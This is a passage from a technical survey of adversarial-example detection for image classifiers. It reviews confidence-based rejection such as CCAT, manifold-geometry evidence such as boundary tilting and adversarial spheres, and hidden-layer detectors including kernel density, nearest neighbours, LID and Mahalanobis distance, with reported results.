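In the first three columns, the budget is the same as in training, and CCAT beat adversarial training only on SVHN. Its clearest gain was against ℓ2 attacks, which neither network was trained on, although about half of them still succeeded on CIFAR-10. CCAT was also more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, with an error of 6.7% after rejection, compared with 15.5% for adversarial training. So training can make softmax confidence useful for detecting attacks, but the defence was far from reliable on colour photographs.

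The evaluation also showed that a tester could easily overestimate CCAT's robustness by relying on a single attack run. On SVHN, the most successful run produced an error of 23.6%, but combining all the runs raised it to 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, combining the runs raised the error only from 52.1% to 56.0%.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) retested CCAT with stronger attacks. An image counted as a success if the network labelled the clean version correctly and either rejected or correctly labelled every attacked version tested. On MNIST, CCAT failed on 16.8% of images, compared with 7.4% in the original test. Roughly two percentage points of the difference may come from counting rejected clean images as failures.

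On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, CCAT succeeded on 27.7% of images. An adversarially trained network succeeded on 47.6% without a threshold and 50.0% with a plain confidence threshold, which rejected 13% of clean test images. CCAT kept a large advantage in one case, on MNIST with a budget of 0.4, larger than the one used in training. There it succeeded on 75.5% of images, while adversarial training with a confidence threshold succeeded on none.

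CCAT also rejects images that have barely changed. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues made it reject 99.3% of the test images by changing each pixel by at most 0.02. This is unsurprising given the training target, in which the probability of the correct class falls below 0.6, roughly the threshold Stutz and colleagues used on SVHN, at about 6% of the perturbation budget. On MNIST, 6% of the budget is a change of about 0.02, though the threshold there may have been different.

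An attacker who only wants to stop a system from working can succeed by making it reject inputs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to take over. When they counted rejecting an image perturbed by up to 5% of the budget as a failure, CCAT failed on every CIFAR-10 image tested, and adversarial training with a confidence threshold failed on 50.1%. On CIFAR-10, however, 5% of the budget is 0.4/255, less than one step between pixel values in an 8-bit image, so an attacker could make these changes only by feeding unrounded pixel values directly into the network.

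### Learned rejection scores

Pang and colleagues point out that the probability of the true class, which they call true confidence, would be a much better score than the probability of the class the network chose. For inputs with a softmax confidence above 1/2, true confidence is also above 1/2 if the network is right, because the true class is the chosen class. If the network is wrong, the chosen class has more than half the probability, so true confidence is below 1/2. A threshold of 1/2 on true confidence would therefore separate right from wrong answers perfectly on these inputs, however the attacker made them.

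Computing true confidence requires the correct label, which a deployed detector does not have. Pang and colleagues therefore train a small additional network A to estimate it from the classifier's features:

rectified confidence = softmax confidence × A(x)

The output of A lies between 0 and 1 and ideally equals the probability of the true class divided by the probability of the chosen class. For a panda classified as "gibbon" with probability 0.90, where "panda" gets 0.08, the ideal output is about 0.09 and the rectified confidence is 0.08. For a correctly classified image, the ideal output is 1, which leaves softmax confidence unchanged.

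Pang and colleagues prove that the separation holds even if A is only approximately right. If A's output is within ξ/2 of the ideal value and softmax confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), then rectified confidence is above 1/2 for right answers and below 1/2 for wrong ones. For example, if A's error is at most 0.1, softmax confidence must be above 0.56. The theorem does not guarantee that A will be this accurate on adversarial inputs. An attacker can search for inputs on which A is less accurate, so robustness now depends on A rather than on the classifier.

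The measured gains were small. Pang and colleagues attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of projected gradient descent at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy on accepted inputs was 57.3% with softmax confidence and 58.2% with rectified confidence, and the AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.776. Adding the learned score to CCAT raised accuracy from 51.7% to 53.9%. Switching to an attack that tries several wrong classes as targets made a much bigger difference than changing the score, lowering the two CCAT figures to 34.2% and 36.5%.

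They also measured how much perturbation an attacker needs to fool the classifier and the detector together. With rectified confidence, fooling both took 2.6 times as much perturbation in ℓ∞, and 3.8 times as much in ℓ2, as fooling the classifier alone. However, the attack had to achieve a score above the training set's median. A detector with that threshold would reject about half of the training images, so the attack would be easier at any practical threshold.

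Rectified confidence lost its small advantage when Chen and colleagues retested it. It succeeded on 48.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 50.0% for plain softmax confidence on an adversarially trained network. Chen and colleagues did better with a method that uses no learned score. It searches a small region around each input and rejects the input if the predicted label changes. Unlike softmax confidence, this directly tests whether the input is close to a decision boundary. With the same kind of adversarial training, the method succeeded on 56.7% of images, but it requires extra computation for every input.

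*ATRO* (2020) learns a rejection rule separate from the class probabilities by training a rejection function and a classifier together on adversarial inputs. It notes that such a function can reject inputs that no confidence threshold could. This flexibility did not help in Pang and colleagues' comparison, where ATRO's accuracy on accepted inputs was 36.0% under the 100-step attack. Part of the gap between ATRO and ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold comes from the classifier itself, since ATRO reached 73.4% on clean images, compared with 86.5% for the other method.

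### Softmax confidence in work from 2025 and 2026

Kalita and Singh's 2026 test used softmax confidence as the baseline for a newer method. *HALO* (2025) attacks the same score in its original use, detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The attack changes an unfamiliar image to make the softmax output less uniform, so the detector accepts it, or changes a familiar image to make the output more uniform, so the detector rejects it. *HALO* describes the attack as effective against the maximum softmax probability and two other scores, GEN and ODIN, which also depend on how uniform the output is.

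*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) uses the softmax output differently, by measuring how unstable an image's classification becomes when parts of the image are covered. Adversarial images consistently scored higher on this measure than clean ones, and the detector rejects any image that scores above a fixed threshold. This could catch an input that has high confidence but loses its label when part of the image is hidden. An attacker who knows about the detector could look for a perturbation that passes the test, just as earlier attackers looked for one with high confidence.

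*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) discusses two existing detectors of adversarial inputs, local intrinsic dimensionality and the Mahalanobis distance. Both compute their scores from the network's hidden layers.

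## Do adversarial inputs leave the region of the training data? Geometric evidence

A support measure can detect an adversarial input only if the input lands somewhere the training data do not cover. This assumption has two versions. The off-manifold claim is that the perturbation moves the image away from all natural images. The wrong-region claim is that the perturbed image lies far from natural images of the class the network now assigns to it. A detector that ignores the assigned class needs the off-manifold claim to be true, while one that compares the input with training examples of its assigned class can rely on the wrong-region claim.

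A 28 × 28 image of a handwritten 3 has 784 pixel values, but a few properties, such as slant, size and thickness, account for much of the difference between one 3 and another. Natural images may therefore lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. This assumed surface is called the data manifold. Tangent directions run along it toward other natural images, and normal directions lead off it.

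Either claim can hold without the other. If a network labels an ordinary photograph of a panda "gibbon", the photograph is on the manifold but far from the gibbon images, so only the wrong-region claim holds. If an image off the manifold produces hidden activations typical of gibbon images, the wrong-region claim fails in latent space.

In pixel space, the wrong-region claim follows if the manifolds of different classes are separated by a minimum distance and the attacker's perturbation is smaller than half that distance, as *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) assumes. An image that starts on the panda manifold must then stay closer to that manifold than to the gibbon manifold. The off-manifold claim doesn't follow, because the perturbed image could still lie on the panda manifold. The argument also doesn't carry over to latent space, where a small change in pixels can become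 a large change in activations.

### Boundaries that tilt

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, give a reason to expect adversarial inputs to lie off the data manifold. They first object to the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. An attacker can change a logit more when the image has more pixels, but the logit itself also grows. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s to about 50 times as many pixels, the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier were just as visible as before.

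Tanay and Griffin's alternative starts from the fact that training data constrain a decision boundary only where there are data. The boundary must separate the classes where it crosses the data manifold, but beyond the manifold it can tilt until it lies close to the data, with almost no loss of accuracy. For data that follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, they calculate that tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° toward the low-variance direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of inputs.

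However, the tilt brings the boundary much closer. An input one standard deviation from the centre was 0.99 from the original boundary and is only 0.16 from the tilted one. Nearly all of that shorter step runs in the flat direction and ends about 150 standard deviations from the centre of the data in that direction. An exact density model would flag the resulting input.

Tanay and Griffin tested the idea on linear classifiers of 3s and 7s, varying the regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. They measured the boundary's tilt as an angle from the classifier that assigns each image to the nearer class average. The angle rose from about 4° under the strongest regularisation to about 83° under the weakest. When regularisation was weak, test error rose, the boundary tilted toward directions of low variance, and the perturbations became smaller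 and looked like noise. They only hypothesise that the idea extends to deep networks.

If tilting is the cause, training that removes the tilt should also make adversarial inputs look more natural. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training does this, and reports that training against stronger attacks brought adversarial inputs closer to their projections onto the image manifold. Adversarial inputs to the most robust classifiers might therefore be the hardest for a support measure to detect.

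### Measured distances from the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far ordinary adversarial inputs lie from the manifold. The manifold of natural images is unknown, so they built FONTS, a dataset with a known manifold. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with each letter randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. To find the point on the manifold nearest to an attacked letter, they kept its typeface and class fixed and adjusted the transformation until the rendered letter matched the attacked one as closely as possible.

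For EMNIST, a dataset of real handwriting, they had to estimate the manifold. They found the 50 nearest neighbours of each attacked image x̃ and took the smallest flat subspace containing the clean image x and those neighbours. They then used least squares to find π(x̃), the closest point to x̃ in that subspace, and computed the distance ‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖₂.

The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.3 and stopped when the label changed. On FONTS, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original letter, so the distance to the manifold was about the size of the whole perturbation. The perturbations therefore left the manifold almost at right angles. The result was the same on EMNIST, despite the crude estimate.

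These measurements support the off-manifold claim, but almost any perturbation would produce similar ones. In 784 dimensions, a random step of length 1 from a point on a 50-dimensional subspace ends about 0.97 away from that subspace. Harmless noise would therefore also leave the manifold nearly at right angles. Stutz and colleagues also warn that their distance cannot be used for detection, because computing it requires the clean image.

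They add a mathematical argument for why attacks head off the manifold. Suppose a well-trained classifier has the same low loss at every point of the manifold near x. Moving a short way along any tangent direction t then leaves the loss unchanged, so

∇g(x) · t = 0

where g is the expected loss. The gradient is perpendicular to every tangent direction, and an attack that follows it leaves the manifold. The argument fails wherever the classifier makes mistakes on nearby natural images, because the loss is not constant there.

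The more recent *GeoDetect* (2026) studies CLIP, which represents images and text in a shared latent space, and finds that the representations of adversarial images have more of their energy in directions that clean images rarely use. In its mathematical model, the best attack multiplies each component of the representation by λ/(σ + λ), where σ reflects how much clean data use that direction and λ is a positive constant. With λ = 1, a direction with σ = 9 keeps 10% of its component and one with σ = 0.01 keeps 99%, so the rarely used directions make up a larger share of the resulting representation.

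The claim that adversarial inputs lie in the wrong region depends on defining that region from the training data, because the region a network assigns to a class can extend far beyond that data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls the network's region the perceptual manifold of the class. Across many models, natural images of other classes were only slightly closer to the "truck" region than random noise was.

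### Errors on the spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Spheres* that a classifier can have adversarial inputs on the manifold itself. Their data are points on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to classify which sphere a point is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points.

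They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, rescaling the attacked point to its original length after every step so that it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true class. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

An exact density measure cannot flag these errors, since the data are equally dense everywhere on a sphere. Distance to the training data can be misleading. Two random points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, but a random outer point and a random inner point are typically only 1.64 apart. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that an outer point is therefore generally closer to inner points than to other outer points, so a nearest-neighbour classifier fails. It also argues that a different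 method can learn a near-perfect, robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on a high-dimensional sphere can hardly avoid being close to most points. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are farthest from a typical point when they form a cap around one pole. But almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to its equator, and even a small cap reaches nearly that far. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million raises it only to about 0.23.

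A simpler network shows how such rare errors can arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable axes. After Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, even though at least 325 of its axes had the wrong length. A random point depends a little on every axis, so the errors in length average out, but an attacker can move a point toward a single axis whose length is wrong. When they trained the same network on 50 million points, every axis had the right length and no errors remained.

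Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on this dataset, adversarial inputs have no identifying characteristic that a detector could find. That conclusion may not extend to photographs. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, whereas researchers assume that images lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. When Gilmer and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions below 100, their attack found no errors, though some may have existed.

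They also found that the sphere's geometry does not explain errors on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. A second hypothetical set lay beyond a boundary in a low-variance direction, as boundary tilting would produce. It contained just 0.01% of the digits, but its average distance was only 0.084.

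### Searches through generative models

Researchers look for on-manifold errors in images by using a generative model in place of the unknown manifold. The model turns a short code into an image, so an attacker who changes the code instead of the pixels gets only images that the model can produce. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) pairs a generator with an inverter, which finds the code for a given image. The search then tries codes increasingly far from that one until the classifier's label changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that on handwritten digits, the resulting changes were around the relevant parts of the image, whereas ordinary attacks scatter noise.

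Stutz and colleagues followed gradients through the generative model instead of sampling codes:

maximise the loss of f(dec(z + ζ)), with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

Here z is the image's code, ζ the change to that code, dec the decoder that turns a code into an image, and f the classifier. They trained a separate decoder for each class, so that changing the code should not change the true class. On FONTS they could also use the exact manifold.

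Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial inputs on every dataset, including FONTS, whose manifold is known exactly, but these were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the pixels more. As they increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the test error, while that of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial inputs are simply generalisation errors that an attacker has searched for rather than come across by chance.

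*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) found instead that networks more robust to ordinary attacks also tended to be more robust to changes in the code. The two results may be compatible, because Stutz and colleagues varied only the amount of training data and say that other architectures or training methods could give different results.

A decoder's output is not always natural, which weakens the evidence from real images. Some of Stutz and colleagues' attacked letters were malformed, and most of their attacked faces were not very realistic. The evidence for errors exactly on the manifold is therefore strongest for the spheres and FONTS, where the experimenters knew the manifold.

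Newer attacks use diffusion models, which produce much more realistic images. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes several, including Diff-PGD, which uses a diffusion model during the attack to keep images close to the natural distribution. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the latent code of a pretrained diffusion autoencoder, which favours smooth, spatially coherent perturbations, but an image with a smooth perturbation can still lie off the manifold.

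*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) looks for ordinary driving conditions that cause errors in a road-mapping system. It finds the code of a real driving scene and searches nearby codes for shadows and road textures that make the map worse, while keeping the road layout fixed. A shadow may change many pixels a lot, so these inputs need not fit within a small perturbation budget. If the shadows are realistic, there is no reason to expect a support measure to reject them.

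Staying strictly on a generator's manifold also limits the attacker. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that a code of k numbers allows a search in at most k dimensions. Its method adds the difference between two generated images to the original image. This doubles the limit to 2k, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be on the manifold.

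### Conditions that would rule out adversarial inputs

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, asked what a classifier would need in order to have no confident errors on or off the manifold. They give two conditions:

1. The classifier is certain and correct on every training image, and on every version of it under transformations that preserve the class, such as small shifts.
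2. Its uncertainty is high everywhere except in small neighbourhoods around those images.

The classifier's output is continuous, so each training image has a neighbourhood where the output stays confident and correct. Outside all these neighbourhoods, the second condition makes the output unconfident, so no input can receive a confident wrong label.

Gal and Smith stress that they have not proved that such a classifier exists. The second condition also assumes most of what a detector's designer wants to achieve. The first condition matters because a classifier could otherwise meet the second by rejecting nearly every input. For example, a nearest-neighbour rule that rejects any input far from its training points has no adversarial inputs on the spheres, but it also rejects most genuine points. A classifier whose output does not change under rotation could cover both spheres with only one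 training point on each. On this view, Gilmer and colleagues' network made errors on the manifold because it had not learned that rotation leaves the class unchanged.

Gal and Smith's main candidate is a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many networks that all fit the training data. They measure its uncertainty by

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

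where H is entropy. If two networks give "panda" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, I is 0.64, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two classes. If both give 0.5, I is 0, because they agree that the image is ambiguous. Far from the training data, nothing forces the networks to agree, so I should rise.

They tested this on artificial digits of known density, generated from a two-dimensional latent space. The average density of the images fell as an attack on an ordinary network proceeded. They then built a Bayesian network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an accurate but slow method of sampling networks, and its uncertainty closely followed the density. The table shows how often an attack, or random noise of the same size, changed the label.

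| Perturbation limit | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise | HMC, attack | HMC, noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 32% | 23% |

The attack was only slightly more effective than noise against HMC, although noise did more damage to HMC than to the ordinary network. HMC is too slow for large networks, so a common substitute is dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to imitate many. On MNIST, dropout left "holes", regions far from the training data where the dropout network was confident and HMC was not.

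To exploit the holes, Gal and Smith laid a grid over a two-dimensional latent space, found the points where the network was confident, and decoded those farthest from the training data. Of the resulting unrecognisable images, 76% received a class probability above 0.9, though the test used only 15 images. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes. On attacked photographs of cats and dogs, uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.63 with one dropout network and 0.77 with five.

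### What an exact support measure would catch

Suppose a defender had an exact measure of the data manifold, and another of each class's part of it. Their decisions would be:

| Input | Measure for all classes together | Measure for the assigned class |
|---|---|---|
| Natural image, correct label | accepts | accepts |
| Attacked image off the manifold | rejects | rejects |
| Image on the manifold, wrong label | accepts | rejects |
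| Image with harmless noise, correct label | rejects | rejects |

An exact test of whether an image belongs to its assigned class would catch every error, but it would also make the original classifier unnecessary, because a defender could label an image by checking which class's region contains it.

Both measures would need some tolerance, since even genuine photographs contain noise. *GeoDetect* assumes that clean data lie within a distance α of the manifold and proves that, under its model of the attack, adversarial data lie at least γ away, with γ larger than α. An attacker who can fool the classifier by moving an input less than α off the manifold would evade detection even if the distance were measured exactly.

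An exact measure of the whole manifold would still make attacks harder, because it would rule out large steps off the manifold. The attacker could then use only small steps off the manifold or errors on it. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, on-manifold errors were harder to find, usually needed larger changes to the pixels, and became rarer as the classifier improved.

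## Experiments with distance and density in hidden layers

Nobody has an exact measure of the data manifold for photographs, so detectors use approximations computed from a network's hidden activations. Most studies use one of four measures: the density of training data around the input, the labels of its nearest neighbours, the rate at which neighbours accumulate with distance, or the distance to the class averages, scaled by variance. Scores that compare an input with its assigned class can work if attacked inputs lie outside that class's region, even if they lie inside another's, but the distance to the nearest class average works only if they lie outside the regions of all the classes.

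### Density around the assigned class

The last hidden layer feeds directly into the logits, so images of one class tend to lie close together there. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, scored inputs in this layer as follows:

1. Run the input x through the network and record the assigned class t and the last hidden layer's activations φ(x).
2. Look up the activations φ(xᵢ) of every training image in class t, a set written X_t.
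3. Average a bell-shaped function of the distances between them: K(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)
4. Flag the input if K(x) is below a threshold.

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution to the sum falls with distance. With σ = 1, training images at distances of 0.5, 1 and 3 contribute 0.78, 0.37 and 0.0001. If the bandwidth is too small, genuine inputs fall into gaps between training images, while too large a bandwidth blurs the edge of the class. Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the value that maximizes the likelihood of the training data, which requires no adversarial inputs.

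Two later accounts of the formula differ from the original. Carlini and Wagner omit the minus sign, which would make the score rise with distance, although they too flag inputs with low scores. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the calculation as using logits instead of the last hidden layer.

Feinman and colleagues expected density to miss attacked images that end up very close to the assigned class, so they added a second score, dropout uncertainty, which measures how much the outputs vary over 50 runs with dropout. They tested both scores on several attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in small steps. They used two versions of it. BIM-A stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps, well past the decision boundary. JSMA and their version of Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW)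 change only some of the pixels. The table gives the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images whose scores moved in the expected direction.

| Attack | Lower density than the clean image | Lower density than an equally noisy copy | Higher dropout uncertainty than the clean image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 70.1% | 69.6% | 74.7% |
| BIM-A | 76.4% | 76.8% | 83.4% |
| BIM-B | 98.8% | 99.1% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 91.5% | 89.6% | 93.5% |
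| CW | 92.4% | 90.4% | 92.9% |

Noisy copies are a useful comparison because random noise also moves an image off the manifold in pixel space. In the hidden layer, adversarial perturbations usually lowered the density more than noise of the same size did, so the score does not depend only on the size of the change.

A deployed detector has no clean original to compare with, so these percentages are not detection rates. When Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores in a logistic regression, the AUROC over all attacks was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, with noisy images counted as clean. Unlike a threshold on density alone, the combined detector has to train on adversarial inputs, and Feinman and colleagues generated these with the same attacks they used in the test.

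### Labels of the nearest neighbours

Density depends on a bandwidth. Counting labels among the nearest training images avoids this, at the price of choosing how many neighbours to count. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, find the k training images whose activations are closest to the input's and compute

s(x, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ · [cᵢ = c] / Σᵢ wᵢ

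Here c is the class the network assigned, cᵢ is the label of the i-th neighbour, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if not. The weights wᵢ can be equal or give closer neighbours more influence. If the neighbours are a gibbon at distance 1 and two pandas at distance 2, equal weights give "gibbon" a score of 0.33, and weights of 1/distance² give it 0.67. A low score means few similar training images support the network's answer.

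Carrara and colleagues used only the last pooling layer of OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier, and set k to 1,000. Their detector needed no adversarial inputs for training. To test it, they took 1,000 correctly classified photographs and attacked each with FGSM and with L-BFGS, a slower optimisation method, aiming for a random wrong class. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector was right about 70% of the time on raw activations and 85.0% after whitening, which rotates and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Even the better result means a false-positive rate of 15%, which would be far too high for most uses. With a much lower threshold, the detector rejected less than 2% of the clean images and still caught over half of the L-BFGS images and over 40% of the FGSM ones.

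The hardest attacks to detect were between similar classes. A wine bottle labelled "pop bottle" received one of the highest scores of any attacked image, while a jack-o'-lantern labelled "cellular telephone" scored close to zero. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could choose a similar class, so tests with random targets probably overstate the detector's performance. The detector was also poor at finding natural errors, with an accuracy of 63.6% at the equal-error threshold.

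Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search for neighbours in every layer. Their reasoning is that an attacked panda starts out as a panda in pixel space and ends up as a gibbon at the output, so the neighbours' labels must change somewhere along the way. For each candidate label j, they count the neighbours in all layers that have a different label:

α(x, j) = Σ over layers of the number of neighbours whose label is not j

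They then compare this count with the counts for clean images held out from training, each computed using the image's true label. The p-value of label j is the share of held-out images whose count is at least as high as the count for j. The method outputs the label with the largest p-value and uses that p-value as the prediction's credibility.

Suppose a network has four layers and the method finds 75 neighbours in each, or 300 in total. For a clean panda, 30 neighbours might disagree with "panda". If 300 of 750 held-out images have at least 30 disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 0.4. For an attacked panda, even the label with the fewest disagreeing neighbours might have 200. If only 6 of the held-out images have at least that many, the credibility is 0.008.

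This calibration sets an approximate upper limit on the false-positive rate in advance. If new clean images come from the same source as the held-out ones, the true label will have a p-value of 0.05 or less for at most about 5% of them. Credibility is never lower than the true label's p-value, so rejecting inputs with a credibility of 0.05 or less rejects at most about 5% of clean images. Because the calibration uses no adversarial inputs, it does not guarantee how many attacks the detector will catch.

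The neighbour method sometimes recovered the correct label. On photographs of German traffic signs, it labelled 74.5% of CW images correctly, compared with 3.0% for the ordinary network. For BIM images, accuracy rose only from 6.5% to 13.6%. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that BIM gives an image some real characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why BIM images often fool other networks.

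### How fast neighbours accumulate

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argue that density can fail to distinguish an adversarial point from a clean one. In an example they construct, the two points have the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same kernel density and the same mean distance to their neighbours, but those distances are spread differently.

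Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures the spread. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. The number of dimensions m can therefore be recovered from the growth in volume:

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

LID replaces volume with the number of data points within each radius. If r₁, …, r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

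LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

For distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the four logarithms are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their mean is −0.59, so LID is about 1.7. For distances of 3.6, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, the mean is −0.045 and LID is about 22. In this second case, almost all the neighbours appear at once as the radius grows, as they would in a space of many dimensions.

Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves LID unchanged, so LID does not directly measure distance from the training data. It can still rise when an image leaves the manifold. For example, if an input lies on a flat surface with neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, moving it 4 units straight off the surface changes those distances to about 4.1, 4.5, 5 and 5.7, and raises LID from 1.7 to 5.9. Ma and colleagues also expect an adversarial input to have neighbours from several classes, which together span more dimensions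 than any one class.

Their detector computes a LID value at every layer, including the softmax output, and feeds these values into a logistic regression. Training the regression requires adversarial inputs as one group and clean and noisy images as the other. To save time, each LID estimate uses the 20 or 30 nearest of only 100 random training images. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, about ten of those 100 share the input's class, so at least half of the 20 neighbours usually come from other classes, and the estimate is not very local. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is unstable on such small samples but find that the trained detector compensates for this.

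The table gives their AUROC on CIFAR-10, first for detectors trained on the attack used in the test, then for detectors trained only on the fast gradient method.

| Score | Trained on | Fast gradient | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | CW |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kernel density | same attack | 64.9% | 68.4% | 98.7% | 85.8% | 91.4% |
| Dropout uncertainty | same attack | 70.5% | 81.6% | 97.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% |
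| LID | same attack | 82.4% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| Kernel density | fast gradient | 64.9% | 69.2% | 89.7% | 85.7% | 91.2% |
| Dropout uncertainty | fast gradient | 70.5% | 81.7% | 2.7% | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| LID | fast gradient | 82.4% | 82.3% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 93.3% |

LID did best in every column. Dropout uncertainty scored 97.3% on BIM-B when the detector was trained on that attack, but 2.7% when it was trained on the fast gradient method, so training on the tested attack can hide a serious weakness. Most attacks raise uncertainty, but BIM-B pushes images so far past the boundary that the dropout runs agree on the wrong label more than they agree on the labels of clean images. A detector trained on BIM-B therefore flags low uncertainty, while one trained on the fast gradient method flags high uncertainty. Each rule works on the attack used to train it, so a defender would have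 to know in advance which attack to expect.

### Distance scaled by variance

Kernel density and LID, as these detectors use them, treat every direction in the hidden layer alike. But a step in a direction where the training data vary widely is less unusual than an equal step in a direction where they hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. If the class follows a normal distribution, its density is about 1,800 times higher at (2, 0) than at (0, 2).

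Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turn this into a detector:

1. Compute the mean activations μ_c of the training images in each class c.
2. Subtract from each training image's activations the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from the differences. Σ records how the activations vary within classes, and all classes share it.
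3. Score an input with activations f by the closest class: M(x) = max over c of −(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)
4. Flag the input if M(x) is below a threshold.

Sharing the covariance matrix helps when each class has few training images. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, fewer than the 512 activations in the last hidden layer of the ResNet that Lee and colleagues tested. A separate covariance matrix for each class would therefore have no inverse, and the distance would be undefined.

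The shared matrix also links this score to softmax. If the activations of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The term −½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f appears in the log-density of every class, so it cancels when classes are compared. Softmax therefore discards this part of the overall density, while the Mahalanobis distance keeps it.

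The effect appears even with a single activation that has variance 1 within each class and class means of −1 and 1. At 1, the mean of the second class, softmax confidence is 0.88 and the squared Mahalanobis distance is 0. At 3, confidence is 0.998 and the squared distance is 4. At 10, confidence is 1 to eight decimal places and the squared distance is 81. Softmax confidence therefore keeps rising even as the activation moves farther from both classes.

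The argument doesn't prove that real activations are normally distributed, since other distributions can lead to the same softmax probabilities. As evidence that they are, Lee and colleagues report that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was as accurate as softmax. This result is better evidence that the distances separate the classes than that a normal distribution fits the outer edge of each class, where a detector has to set its threshold.

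Lee and colleagues added a step that moves the input slightly in the direction that raises its score, x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓM(x)). In their experiments, this made clean and unfamiliar inputs easier to separate. They also compute a score at the end of each block of layers and add the scores with learned weights. Computing the distance at a single layer requires only clean data, but in the experiments on attacks, they chose ε and the layer weights using adversarial inputs made from 10% of the test images.

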